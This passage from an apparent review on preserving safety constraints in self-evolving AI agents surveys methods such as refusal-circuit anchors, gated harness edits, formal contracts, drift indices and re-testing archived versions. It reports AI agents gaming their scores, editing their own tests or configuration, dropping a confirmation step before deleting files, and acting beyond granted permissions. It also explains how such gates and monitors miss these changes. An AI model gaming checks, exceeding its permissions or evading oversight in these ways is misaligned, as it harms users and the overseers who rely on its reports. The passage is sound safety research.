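The anchor barely reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's score on the capability tests, from 64.72% to 64.58%. That model's unconstrained refusal rate matches Qwen3-4B's to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error.

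Comparison runs used an explicit safety reward from the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained for Safe RLHF. The models lost less safety than they did with no constraint, but they also gained less ability. The paper concludes that the reward interferes with learning the task. That may be so, but the paper reports trying several weights only for the anchor, and a better weight for the reward might have closed some of the gap.

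The paper gives the anchor's weight, $\lambda$, as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In the paper's tests of different weights on the Llama model, refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5, so the main results probably used 0.8. Larger weights also make the model refuse harmless requests. For 0.8, the paper reports only that the model refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 ordinary requests, which could still mean one in six.

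The paper proves that if the anchor penalty ends up no higher than $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing a harmful prompt has changed by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The theorem doesn't ensure that training keeps $\epsilon$ small, and the paper doesn't work out $C$ for any model. The proof also assumes that refusals depend almost entirely on the circuit. In the paper's own experiment, the circuit clearly mattered, but about half of the refusals remained without it. Setting the circuit's features to zero cut the Llama model's refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while doing the same to random features had no systematic effect.

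A model may not have a single refusal circuit. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of neurons that are enough on their own to produce refusals of harmful requests, and without which the rest of the model stops refusing. They found such sets in three models, and each set contained less than 1% of its model's parameters. But repeated searches on the same version of a model found different sets, which overlapped by only 26% on average. The sets also shifted during ordinary safety training, and the overlap between successive versions fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. Circuit-Anchored Evolution, however, identifies its circuit once and assumes that it stays largely the same.

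This doesn't refute the method, because one working circuit may be enough to keep a model refusing, and Yu and colleagues studied safety training rather than self-improvement. But features outside the circuit could come to override it, and the penalty wouldn't detect this.

All these figures measure refusals of openly harmful prompts. To protect the file assistant's habit of asking before deleting anything, a builder would need a new set of prompts, a new search, and evidence that a circuit for asking exists.

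### Steering the weight updates

A builder can also restrict the direction in which training moves the weights. Niu, Xiao and colleagues developed such a method for the opposite problem, which is that safety training often makes a model worse at general tasks (*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2025).

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Collect the layer's inputs on general tasks as the columns of a matrix $K$, so that its outputs are $V = WK$. A change $\Delta$ to the weights leaves these outputs as they were if $\Delta K = 0$, because

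$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = V$$

Niu and colleagues say that changes with this property lie in the null space of $K$. To keep safety updates in this space, they find the input directions that general tasks hardly use and collect them in a matrix $\hat{U}$. They then multiply every safety update by $\hat{U}\hat{U}^T$, which removes the part that would affect general tasks. For example, if a layer has two inputs and general tasks use only the first, an update of 0.3 to the first weight and 0.5 to the second becomes 0 and 0.5.

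This worked well on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts, the share of successful attacks fell from 7.50% to 0.18% for Llama3-8B and from 13.83% to 0.50% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most scores for general ability moved by about a point or less, although Llama's score for following instructions dropped from 96.15% to 93.23%. In the same comparison, the usual KL penalty protected general ability but lost much of the gain in safety.

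A self-evolving agent needs the reverse protection, with $K$ made from safety-relevant situations and the projection applied to task training. The algebra is the same. If two changes each leave the outputs on $K$ unchanged, their sum does too, so in theory drift on those inputs can't build up however many steps the agent takes. In practice, few input directions are completely unused, so the method treats any whose use falls below a small threshold as unused, and the resulting errors could accumulate.

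Stronger protection also reduces how much the model can learn. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample of general tasks from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe. In the reversed method, each additional preference would similarly restrict what the agent can learn about its tasks. The method also provides protection only in situations that resemble those in the sample.

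*RefusalGuard* (2026) does what self-evolution needs by keeping the representations behind refusals stable while a developer trains the model on other tasks. It reports substantially better safety after training in several model families, with competitive task performance. It also draws on earlier findings that refusal depends on several directions in the model's activations, and that directions at right angles can still influence each other. The reversed null-space method therefore calls for caution, since right angles in the sampled situations may not keep safety and task learning separate in others.

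### Gating edits to the harness

The methods so far protect only the weights, so they would not notice an edit to the file assistant's script. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, constrain changes to the harness. Their agent has a safety prompt and a bank of short written skills, such as treating outside content as evidence rather than as instructions. The tools stay fixed. In each round:

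1. The agent works through a set of tasks, some with harmful requests or with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file.
2. A language model reads the failures, picks one component of the harness and proposes a limited edit to it.
3. The old and new harnesses attempt the same tasks.
4. The loop accepts the edit only if it passes the two tests below, and stores it as a new version that people can inspect and undo.

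The tests are

$$J(\text{new}) \ge J(\text{old}) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad G(\text{new}, \text{old}) = 1$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\delta$ the smallest improvement worth having, and $G$ a gate that rejects any edit that makes the agent less safe, less useful on harmless tasks, or clumsier in its use of tools. A gain in reward can't buy off a measured loss of safety, because the gate is separate from the reward. Changing one component at a time also helps to show which edit caused a change in behaviour, which the comparisons in SEABench couldn't do.

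Mao and colleagues also trained the model's weights to use the evolved skills. They tested the results on AgentHarm, which gives an agent both harmful and harmless tasks. The first row shows Qwen3.5-4B before any changes.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Harm score | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.45 | 28.98% | 83.09 |
| Weight training alone | 63.82 | 25.14% | 85.30 |
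| Evolved skills alone | 16.80 | 76.97% | 77.46 |
| Evolved skills and weight training | 12.27 | 83.83% | 71.31 |

Most of the safety gain came from the skills, which people can read. Weight training alone, with the same kind of reward, made the model more harmful. It also cut the agent's success rate on AgentDojo, a test of everyday tool use, from 59.79% to 30.93%. The full method slightly raised the agent's success rate and reduced the share of hidden-instruction attacks that succeeded, from 2.37% to 0.79%.

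The score on harmless tasks fell by nearly 12 points, even though the gate is meant to reject edits that reduce usefulness. About half of the drop came with the skills alone, so some edits passed the gate but still lowered scores on tasks outside its test set. The gate also compares each new harness only with the previous one, so small losses can add up. The rest of the drop came with the weight training, which has no such gate. The drop isn't inevitable, since Qwen3-4B, the other model tested, improved on harmless tasks from 43.57 to 63.43.

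This experiment shows that a loop can evolve a safer harness when safety is one of its objectives. It provides less evidence on whether a preference survives when the loop mainly optimizes for task success.

### Should safety be a limit or a goal?

SafeEvolve's gate rejects losses of safety. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, argue that a limit is not enough, and that safety should be an objective of its own. Their agents write code. They score each version of the harness for functionality, meaning how often the code passes its tests, and for security, meaning how often it withstands known attacks. A version's distance from the ideal is

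$$g = \max_j \; \lambda_j \, |z_j^* - f_j|$$

where $f_j$ is its score on objective $j$, $z_j^*$ the best score any version has achieved on that objective, and $\lambda_j$ the objective's weight. The loop prefers the version with the smaller $g$. This is called the Tchebycheff rule, and it judges a version only by its largest weighted shortfall.

Suppose the best scores so far are 90% on each objective, and the weights are equal. Version X has 90% functionality and 60% security, and version Y has 75% on both. X's largest weighted shortfall is $0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.15$ and Y's is $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$, so Y wins. The two versions have the same simple average. X would win under a hard constraint of at least 60% security, because both versions pass it and X is more functional.

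The loop runs this comparison under several sets of weights at once and keeps the best version for each. At the end, it selects the version whose weaker score is highest. The table compares this with other rules on SecRepoBench, a benchmark whose tasks come from real software projects.

| Rule for keeping a version | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
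| Functionality only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Hard constraint on security | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The hard constraint barely improved security, as expected from a rule that gives no credit for progress beyond the threshold. But the result depends on where the threshold is set. A 90% threshold would prevent the loop from settling at 60% security, although it might reject every early version. The evaluation also reused the 30 tasks the loop had evolved on. With so few tasks, the 6.7-point lead over the weighted sum on the combined measure amounts to two tasks. The six-task lead in security is more convincing.

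On tasks with unfamiliar kinds of flaws, which are a harder test, the Harmony Harness kept 20.0 of the 36.6 points of security it had gained. A method that combined both objectives into one score kept none of its 20.0-point gain. Evolving for functionality alone reduced security below the original harness's level, by 3.4 points on these tasks and 7.1 on a second benchmark. Each drop amounts to only one or two tasks, but it fits the wider pattern of safety loss in loops that select for task success.

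The argument for making safety an objective works best when people want as much of it as they can get, as with resistance to attack, and less well when they want to prohibit something. Suppose one version of the file assistant always asks before deleting and tidies 60% of folders, while another asks 90% of the time and tidies 80%. If the best scores so far are 100% for asking and 90% for tidying, the Tchebycheff rule with equal weights gives the first version 0.15 and the second 0.05. Lower is better, so the rule would replace the assistant that always asks. A builder could use a hard constraint for what people forbid and a separate objective for what they would like more of.

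Yu, Miculicich and colleagues also report that functionality and security often improved together in their tests. Their loop rarely had to sacrifice much of one to improve the other, so its success is little evidence that it would work for preferences that make a task slower or harder.

### Proving what the agent may output

All of the methods above rely on samples, so a violation can still occur in a situation that nobody tested. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, replace samples with proof for some preferences. In their system, a language model writes the agent as a program that itself calls language models, and the program has to satisfy a formal contract. The search for the best agent $f$ becomes

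$$\max_f \; \text{average reward} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x: \; \Phi(x) \rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x))$$

where $\Phi$ describes the inputs the agent must handle and $\Psi$ states what must be true of its output. The reward depends on a set of examples, but the contract covers every valid input.

Nobody can prove in general what a language model will say, so each call to a model goes through a guard:

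1. The guard asks the model for an answer.
2. A program checks the answer against the contract for that call.
3. If the answer fails, the guard tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to five times in all.
4. If every answer fails, the guard runs a fallback, a simple program that a proof checker has already shown to satisfy the contract.

Every output of the guard has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it meets the contract. Because the proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, the guarantee holds however training changes them, which is what a self-evolving agent needs.

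In a proof-writing task, the agent has to add annotations to a program so that a checker can confirm the program is correct. The agent could cheat by altering the program to make it easier to verify. The contract forbids this by requiring the output to match the input apart from the annotations, and the fallback returns the program unchanged. In the customer-service tasks, a separate checker applies the company's rules to every tool call. The table compares evolution with and without contracts. With contracts, there were no violations on any of the tests.

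| Task | Success without contracts | Violations without contracts | Success with contracts | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof annotations, HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| Proof annotations, DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

Contracts prevented violations and also raised success, probably because once cheating was blocked, the search had to find real solutions. Some gains are small in absolute terms. Only 38 airline tasks were left for testing, so the improvement there is about three tasks. The fallback keeps the agent within the rules but rarely completes the task. Used alone, it solved at most 5.4% of tasks in every test except DafnyBench, where it solved 29.3% because some programs needed no annotations.

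A contract of this kind would have protected the file assistant's question. For every file $F$ and time $t$, it could require

$$\text{deleted}(F, t) \rightarrow \text{the user approved deleting } F \text{ before } t$$

The fallback would be to leave the file alone. A program can check the rule using the log of the assistant's actions. The rule would hold however the assistant rewrote its clean-up script, provided every deletion had to pass through the guard. A similar rule about refund eligibility would have stopped the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds to get good ratings, whatever lesson it had stored in memory.

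Logic works well for such preferences because they concern recorded events, such as who approved what and in which order. It works less well for preferences that require judgement, because no simple program can determine whether the user understood the question, whether an answer was considerate, or whether the user would miss a particular photo. A builder could use a preference model to judge these things inside the contract, but the proof would then show only that the preference model had approved. An agent can also follow a rule literally but defeat its purpose, for instance by asking for approval to delete 500 files at once in a message that the user is unlikely to read to the end.

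The guarantee also depends on parts that people supply. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the checkers work correctly, that the stated properties of the program's building blocks are true, and that translating the verified program into Python preserves its meaning. If the refund checker encodes the policy incorrectly, the agent is guaranteed to follow that incorrect version.

### Measuring how far an agent has drifted

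Where nobody can write a contract, a builder might at least measure how much an agent has changed and stop it when it has changed too much. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index for this purpose:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

The drift index measures changes in meaning, the overall spread of answers, features such as length and layout, and word choice. Each term compares current answers with the first ones, so gradual drift also counts. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights using examples that people had labelled as drifted or not, and the loop stops when the index exceeds 0.44.

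The experiment used 189 tasks, divided equally among code, mathematics and truthfulness. Qwen3-8B answered each task and then revised its answer for up to 20 cycles.

| Type of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

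More than half of the 170 violations were fabrications, and another 48 were overconfident claims. The violations didn't stop the loop, because it halts for violations only when the constraint score falls to zero. Otherwise, it lists the broken constraints in the model's next prompt, with an instruction to fix them.

The experiment can't show whether the safeguards helped, because Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the loop without them. They say only that an unmonitored loop would probably drift more. The experiment also doesn't test self-evolution in the sense used here. The model revises its answers in response to prompts, and its weights never change, so nothing carries over from one task to the next.

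Some of the paper's reported results contradict each other. It states that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning their quality stopped changing, but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. Elsewhere it uses 91.5%, while a figure caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge. The paper also reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, although converged tasks were supposed to stop early.

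The index also shares KL divergence's basic problem of measuring difference rather than harm. Correcting a wrong answer counts as drift. But removing the confirmation question from the file assistant's script might change one line in a hundred and give an index of about 0.02, far below the threshold. Even a complete change of subject may not reach the threshold, because the first term is typically about 0.5 when two answers have unrelated meanings, which adds only $0.38 \times 0.5 = 0.19$ to the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that the index can't detect a bad starting point because it measures distance from that point.

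### What the tests have in common

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The Harmony Harness ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the proof-writing agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those tests were about secure code and unaltered programs. Larger models may follow written constraints more reliably, but they may also be better at finding ways around them. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

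The constraints held best where a program could check them. In a single experiment, SAHOO recorded no violations in code and mathematics but 170 in truthfulness, where someone has to judge whether a claim is fabricated. SEVerA's zero violations likewise depend on contracts that a program can evaluate. Refusals are also easy to recognise, which partly explains why so many studies use them as a proxy for safety in general.

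Few of the tests put the preference in conflict with task success. A model that trains itself on mathematics problems loses nothing by continuing to refuse requests for malware. The customer-service agents usually had to follow company policy to complete their tasks. The file assistant's question was an exception, because asking it lowered the selection score.

Most of the methods would have missed the edit that removed the question. The safety circuit and the null space concern the weights, which the edit didn't change, and the drift index would hardly have moved. SafeEvolve's gate and the Harmony Harness could have caught it, but only if someone had chosen to measure whether the agent asked. A contract would have blocked unapproved deletions even in untested situations, but someone would first have had to think of the rule and write it down.

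## Where must the constraint be checked, and who may change it?

A written rule protects the file assistant's user only if something applies it at the right moment. A builder could apply it when the loop scores a candidate, when the loop chooses which version to run, or whenever the running assistant tries to delete a file. The builder also has to decide who may change the rule, because an evolving agent may be able to edit the stored copy.

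### One score steers every descendant

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the objective that guides selection the most leveraged control point in a self-evolving system. A fault in this objective pushes every selection in the same direction, whereas faults elsewhere corrupt particular behaviours. Changing one line of the objective therefore affects every later version.

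In the file assistant, an ordinary bug in the clean-up script lasts only until an edit fixes it, because the fix raises the score. But an edit that restored the missing confirmation question would tidy fewer folders, so the loop would discard that edit every time the model proposed it. If the builder added one line to the score that gave no credit for a folder in which the script deleted something without asking, the loop would instead discard the versions that lack the question.

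The score also has to be reliable. *DarwinX* (2026) points out that an agent can get different results on the same tasks from one run to the next, even when the language model's random sampling is turned off. A loop that tests each candidate only once may keep one that scored well by chance.

### When an agent grades itself

An agent that judges its own changes is likely to approve its own mistakes. Suppose the assistant's model wrongly believes that users don't mind unasked deletions, and as a result one in ten of its proposed changes removes the step of asking first. If an independent judge misses a tenth of these faulty proposals, the ones it approves make up 1% of all proposals. If the same model is the judge, it may approve the full 10%, because it still holds the belief that produced them. If the accepted versions then judge later ones, nothing in the loop corrects the belief. An agent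 that can edit its tests can raise its score even more directly, by changing the tests.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept most of the grading outside the agents' control. Their system starts with one coding agent, which reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The underlying language model stays fixed. The system scores versions on public coding benchmarks and archives every version that can still edit code. A fixed program picks parents from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring.

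Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Much of the gain seems real, because the best agent also solved 28.9% of tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark it hadn't evolved on, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. But in a separate run with a different score, one agent got a perfect result without fixing the fault that the score was meant to measure, and beat the best honest attempt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents in that run, and they found that such cases were more frequent when they left it visible.

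Hiding the code helps, but the agent and its grader are becoming less separate. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, a coding agent whose best version so far makes the next edits to its entire codebase. *DarwinX* mentions a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine whose evaluators evolve along with the agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also suggest letting agents rewrite the rules for choosing parents, which they had kept fixed to save computation, not as a safety measure.

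### A permission that went out of date

Even a score that no agent can alter may become misleading, because it records how a version performed under the test conditions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when those conditions change. In its experiments, a fixed language model repeatedly edits a small program that carries out protected actions, such as reading private data. The loop tests the edits and usually keeps the passing program that uses the fewest resources. An independent record shows every unauthorised action and every permitted request left undone, so a program can't pass by refusing everything.

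Their main example is a program that remembers a permission:

1. The first program, the founder, asks the service for permission before every action. A check costs 12 units and an action costs 1, so ten actions cost 130 units.
2. An edited version stores the answer together with the version number of the user's access token, a kind of digital pass. Before each later action it only looks up that number, for 1 unit, and asks for permission again if the number has changed. Ten actions now cost about 32 units.
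3. The edited version passes every test, because withdrawing a permission has always changed the number.
4. The service then introduces delegation, so that one person's permission can depend on another's. If the second person loses permission, the first person's token keeps its old version number.
5. The edited version goes on acting without permission. The founder asks every time and still works correctly.

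The shortcut was sound when the loop accepted it. To see how often this kind of failure occurs and lasts, the researchers ran the loop 72 separate times. Half the runs used delegation, and half used a similar change that let the service reclassify a resource. The new rule took effect after four generations. By then, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe under it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. But Qwen's programs failed most persistently in other parts of the study, so this result doesn't make it the safest editor.

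All the loops received the new rule and updated tests at the same time and continued for six more generations. Loops that edited and re-tested the current program repaired it quickly. The table shows that loops that chose from an archive made quick repairs only if they re-tested the program they were about to run.

| What had to pass the updated tests | Unsafe at the end, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
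|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the loop used stored results | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the version being edited | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the version about to run | 0 | 72 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 of 72 | 0 |

Re-testing only the version being edited ensured that the model started from safe programs, but the system still used stored results to choose which program to run. Over the six generations, it chose an unsafe program 132 times, and in 123 of those cases a new proposal that passed the updated tests was already available. Re-testing the program about to run increased the number of tests by 23%.

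### Old scores in working systems

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they used code from existing systems. They ran 48 histories with either OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, or the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. In 22 of the histories, old scores kept the same unsafe programs in service up to the hundredth edit, although every affected archive contained a correct program.

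In one history, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new rule. The archive also held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but their stored scores were lower, so the loop kept choosing the program from the third. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the loop switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the model had written any new code.

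In a matched comparison, the scores were refreshed after 20 edits and the loops then made 40 more. All 48 histories ended fully correct on the original tests, compared with 7 when the loops kept the old scores. The 22 unsafe histories all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the problem isn't limited to that model. On a task built around Casbin, a real permission engine, keeping the old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe, including some with Sonnet's programs. Re-testing again removed the failures.

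On independent tests, which combined events in unfamiliar ways, 3 of the 48 histories with refreshed scores still ended with an unsafe program, and 2 others ended with one that failed to do permitted work. One of the unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the shared number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current. New edits could also bring failures back. In one long history, the program was correct at edit 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, and it was different each time.

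### What runs when nothing passes

A test can detect a failure without ending it. Many loops keep the present version unless a better one turns up. If $A_g$ is the set of versions that pass the tests at generation $g$, and $w_{g-1}$ is the version already running, the next version to run is

$$
w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best version in } A_g & \text{if any version passes} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none does} \end{cases}
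$$

The second line keeps $w_{g-1}$ in service even if it has just failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases, the failed program and both proposed repairs were rejected. In all 14, the rule above left an unsafe program running, while going back to the founder ended the unsafe behaviour. In a longer follow-up, the loop kept a rejected program running for 346 unsafe generations in total, 345 of them with Qwen as the editor.

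A loop can fall back on the founder, on an earlier version, or on a pause until something passes. Any version it falls back on needs to be retested. For each of the 72 histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at the program that had most recently passed the old tests. Under the new rule, 20 of these programs were unsafe and 15 failed in other ways. They also introduced a rule that no existing program satisfied, including the founder, so only a pause was safe. The pause was short, because the model found a correct program after one generation in 23 of 24 histories and after two in the last.

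How quickly a loop recovers depends on which version the model edits. With the three weaker editors, 14 of the 42 failed programs were still unsafe after six generations when the model kept editing the failed code, compared with 1 when it edited the founder. Qwen accounted for most of this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly everything with either approach, though a fallback still prevented unsafe actions during the repairs.

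### What checking costs

The largest experiment tested whether programs can still improve under these safeguards. It followed 288 correct programs through 12 generations of cost-cutting in four kinds of task, with Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder as editors. The first three loops in the table used only half the tests until the fourth generation. Savings are relative to the founder.

| Loop | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct | Average cost saved |
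|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the current version | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edits the founder | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Edits the current version, with a guard that blocks unauthorised actions | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Falls back on a version that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Runs all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The first loop saved the most, but a third of its final programs were wrong, and some of those cost less because they skipped necessary checks. The last two loops saved more than 43%, and all their final programs were correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work, the tests cost more than the edits save. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was 35% to 37% below the founder's.

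The conditions in these experiments favoured checking because the programs were small, the rules were exact, and the tests were assumed to apply them correctly. The model that wrote the edits also didn't change. In a separate trial with airline and retail conversations, agents sometimes proposed an action after the customer had withdrawn consent, but the trial didn't show that evolution made this more common. The study is therefore better evidence of how failures persist than of how often evolution causes them.

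### Inside the objective or outside the agent?

Feng and colleagues want alignment embedded in self-evolution, and they have a good argument for placing preferences inside the objective. An agent whose objective includes the user's wishes has less reason to work against them. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that an ideal realistic agent would also keep those wishes in its objective when it modified itself. An outside barrier has to block every way around it that the agent or the loop finds.

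In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue for enforcing limits outside the agent, through permission systems and sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can affect). An agent that turns experience into lessons can draw the wrong ones or fail to apply the right ones, and they expect safeguards within the agent to be vulnerable to the same failures. They add that wider permissions give an agent more room to improve but make its changes to itself riskier, and that nobody has a principled way to match permissions to an agent's stage of evolution.

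Their benchmark, which measures whether agents become more efficient with experience, shows that lessons can be fragile. After three unrelated tasks, the open-source agent OpenClaw typically processed 13.1% less text than at first when it repeated an earlier task exactly, but 22.2% more on a variation of that task. Jiang and colleagues tested only skills, so they don't show whether safeguards fade in the same way. Agents such as SE-Agent provide stronger evidence that safeguards can fade. SE-Agent refused far fewer harmful requests after evolving, although its model's weights hadn't changed.

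Defenders of the inside approach can reply that a barrier stops an action without improving the agent. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the guard prevented every unauthorised action, but 35 of the 288 final programs still failed to do work they were permitted to do. When the loop applied the full rule in choosing what to run, all 288 were correct. The rule was tested outside the evolving program but inside the process that selected it, which fits Feng and colleagues' idea of embedding.

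Moving a limit outside the agent also doesn't guarantee that it stays fixed. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "evolution agent" that studies records of past work and revises the conditions under which other agents operate. It may add a validator, change a permission rule or add a point at which a person must approve a risky command. The permission system is then outside the agent doing the tasks but still inside the system that evolves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable and able to evaluate and halt the rest. The Two-Gate rule for limiting an agent's capacity depends on the same separation.

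The two approaches can be combined, but they have to share information. Suppose a guard outside the file assistant blocks 999 of every 1,000 unapproved deletions. A script that attempts 10,000 a year will destroy about ten files, while one that attempts ten will probably destroy none. If the guard is active during testing, though, both scripts may look harmless, so the loop has to count blocked attempts as failures. But then a version whose attempts slip past the guard will score better than one whose attempts are blocked. A second check that doesn't affect the score would help reveal such versions.

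The builder must also keep the score, the guard and the fallback where no evolving component can change them. When the rule changes, the builder must treat all earlier passes as invalid. SafeEvolve's gate, for example, tests an edit when the model proposes it, so after a rule change the builder would have to run the gate again on edits the loop had already accepted.

### Who may change the rule

Someone must be able to change the constraint, or the loop will keep enforcing any mistakes in it. *Goedel Machines* requires proof even for changes to the machine's own standard. Agents that rely on tests lack this protection. Making the test easier usually raises the score, so an agent allowed to edit the test could weaken it without any proof that people would be better off.

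It is safer to let the agent propose changes to the rule and leave the decision to people. Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat the human role as an open question. In their system, no person approves individual changes. They consider making human oversight part of the objective, or training models to judge on people's behalf, but see problems with scale, reliability and changing values in each case. People also have to notice when a rule needs changing. In the permission study, the updated tests came with the new rule, but a real service might introduce delegation months before anyone writes a test for it.

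People still decide whether to release some new generations of models. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, as Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026). One was about staying within the scope the user had authorised, and the other was about reporting what it had done.

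Despite both results, the new model could have scored higher if only completed tasks counted. But the decision covered only release. A company can withhold a model from users and still have it write code or training data for the next one. A check before release therefore doesn't by itself control what later models inherit.

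## How can people keep understanding what an agent is becoming?

People need to understand an agent before they can approve a new version of it or notice that a rule has gone out of date. This can be difficult even when the agent changes only text. The open-source agent OpenClaw reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how an agent can alter the text that is supposed to guide it.

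A person may need to know what changed, why the loop kept the change, and what the agent will now do in situations nobody has tried. The file assistant stopped asking its confirmation question, and the loop kept that change because a few more folders then finished within a minute. A user who knows both facts still can't tell whether the assistant will also delete files from a folder shared with colleagues.

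### Keeping changes in a readable form

People can read changes to an agent's instructions, skills and code, but they can't tell from changes in its weights what it will now do. One proposal is therefore to let an agent evolve only by changing text.

Giving up training an agent's weights may limit how capable it becomes. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-training with Absolute-Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1. The SEABench assistants also got better at their tasks by editing only text, but the results can't be compared because the models and tasks were different. To measure any loss, someone would have to evolve the same model once by training its weights and once by editing only text, with the same tasks and computing time.

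Readable changes can still do harm, as SEABench's assistants showed. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey of about 300 papers, finds that how changes go wrong depends more on how a system makes them permanent than on whether it changes text, code or weights. So a builder who moves from weights to text shouldn't expect fewer errors, though they will be easier to find.

Some changes in an agent's behavior also leave no edit to read. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had been instructed to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A reviewer who compared the agent's saved files before and after might have found no difference.

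The amount of text is another obstacle. OpenClaw's public library of skills grew to more than 5,400 within about 60 days of the agent's launch, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. At five minutes a skill, one person would need 450 hours to read them all. Skills that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination, and 5,400 skills form more than 14 million pairs.

Sheth and colleagues suggest a complexity budget, which limits how much each version may differ from the one before. This would keep each review short. But the edit that removed the file assistant's question was small enough to fit any reasonable budget. A long series of small edits can also produce an agent that nobody understands as a whole.

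### Recording why each version survived

A lineage record keeps every version together with the evidence for keeping it. It works best when each edit is small and affects one named part of the agent, as in SafeEvolve. For the file assistant, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and parent | 212, made from 211 |
| Part changed | Clean-up script, confirmation step |
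| Edit | Removed the question and the ten-second wait |
| Model's reason for proposing it | Some folders run over the time limit |
| Reason the loop kept it | 49 of 50 folders tidied, up from 46 |
| Cases that changed | Three folders now finish in time |
| Not tested | Whether the user agreed to each deletion |
| How to undo it | Restore the confirmation step |

Why the model proposed an edit and why the loop kept it need separate lines, because the loop will keep an edit that raises the score whether the model had a good reason for it, a bad one or none. The line about what nobody tested is the most useful. It is also the hardest to fill in, because someone has to think of the user's consent before they can write that the tests don't check for it.

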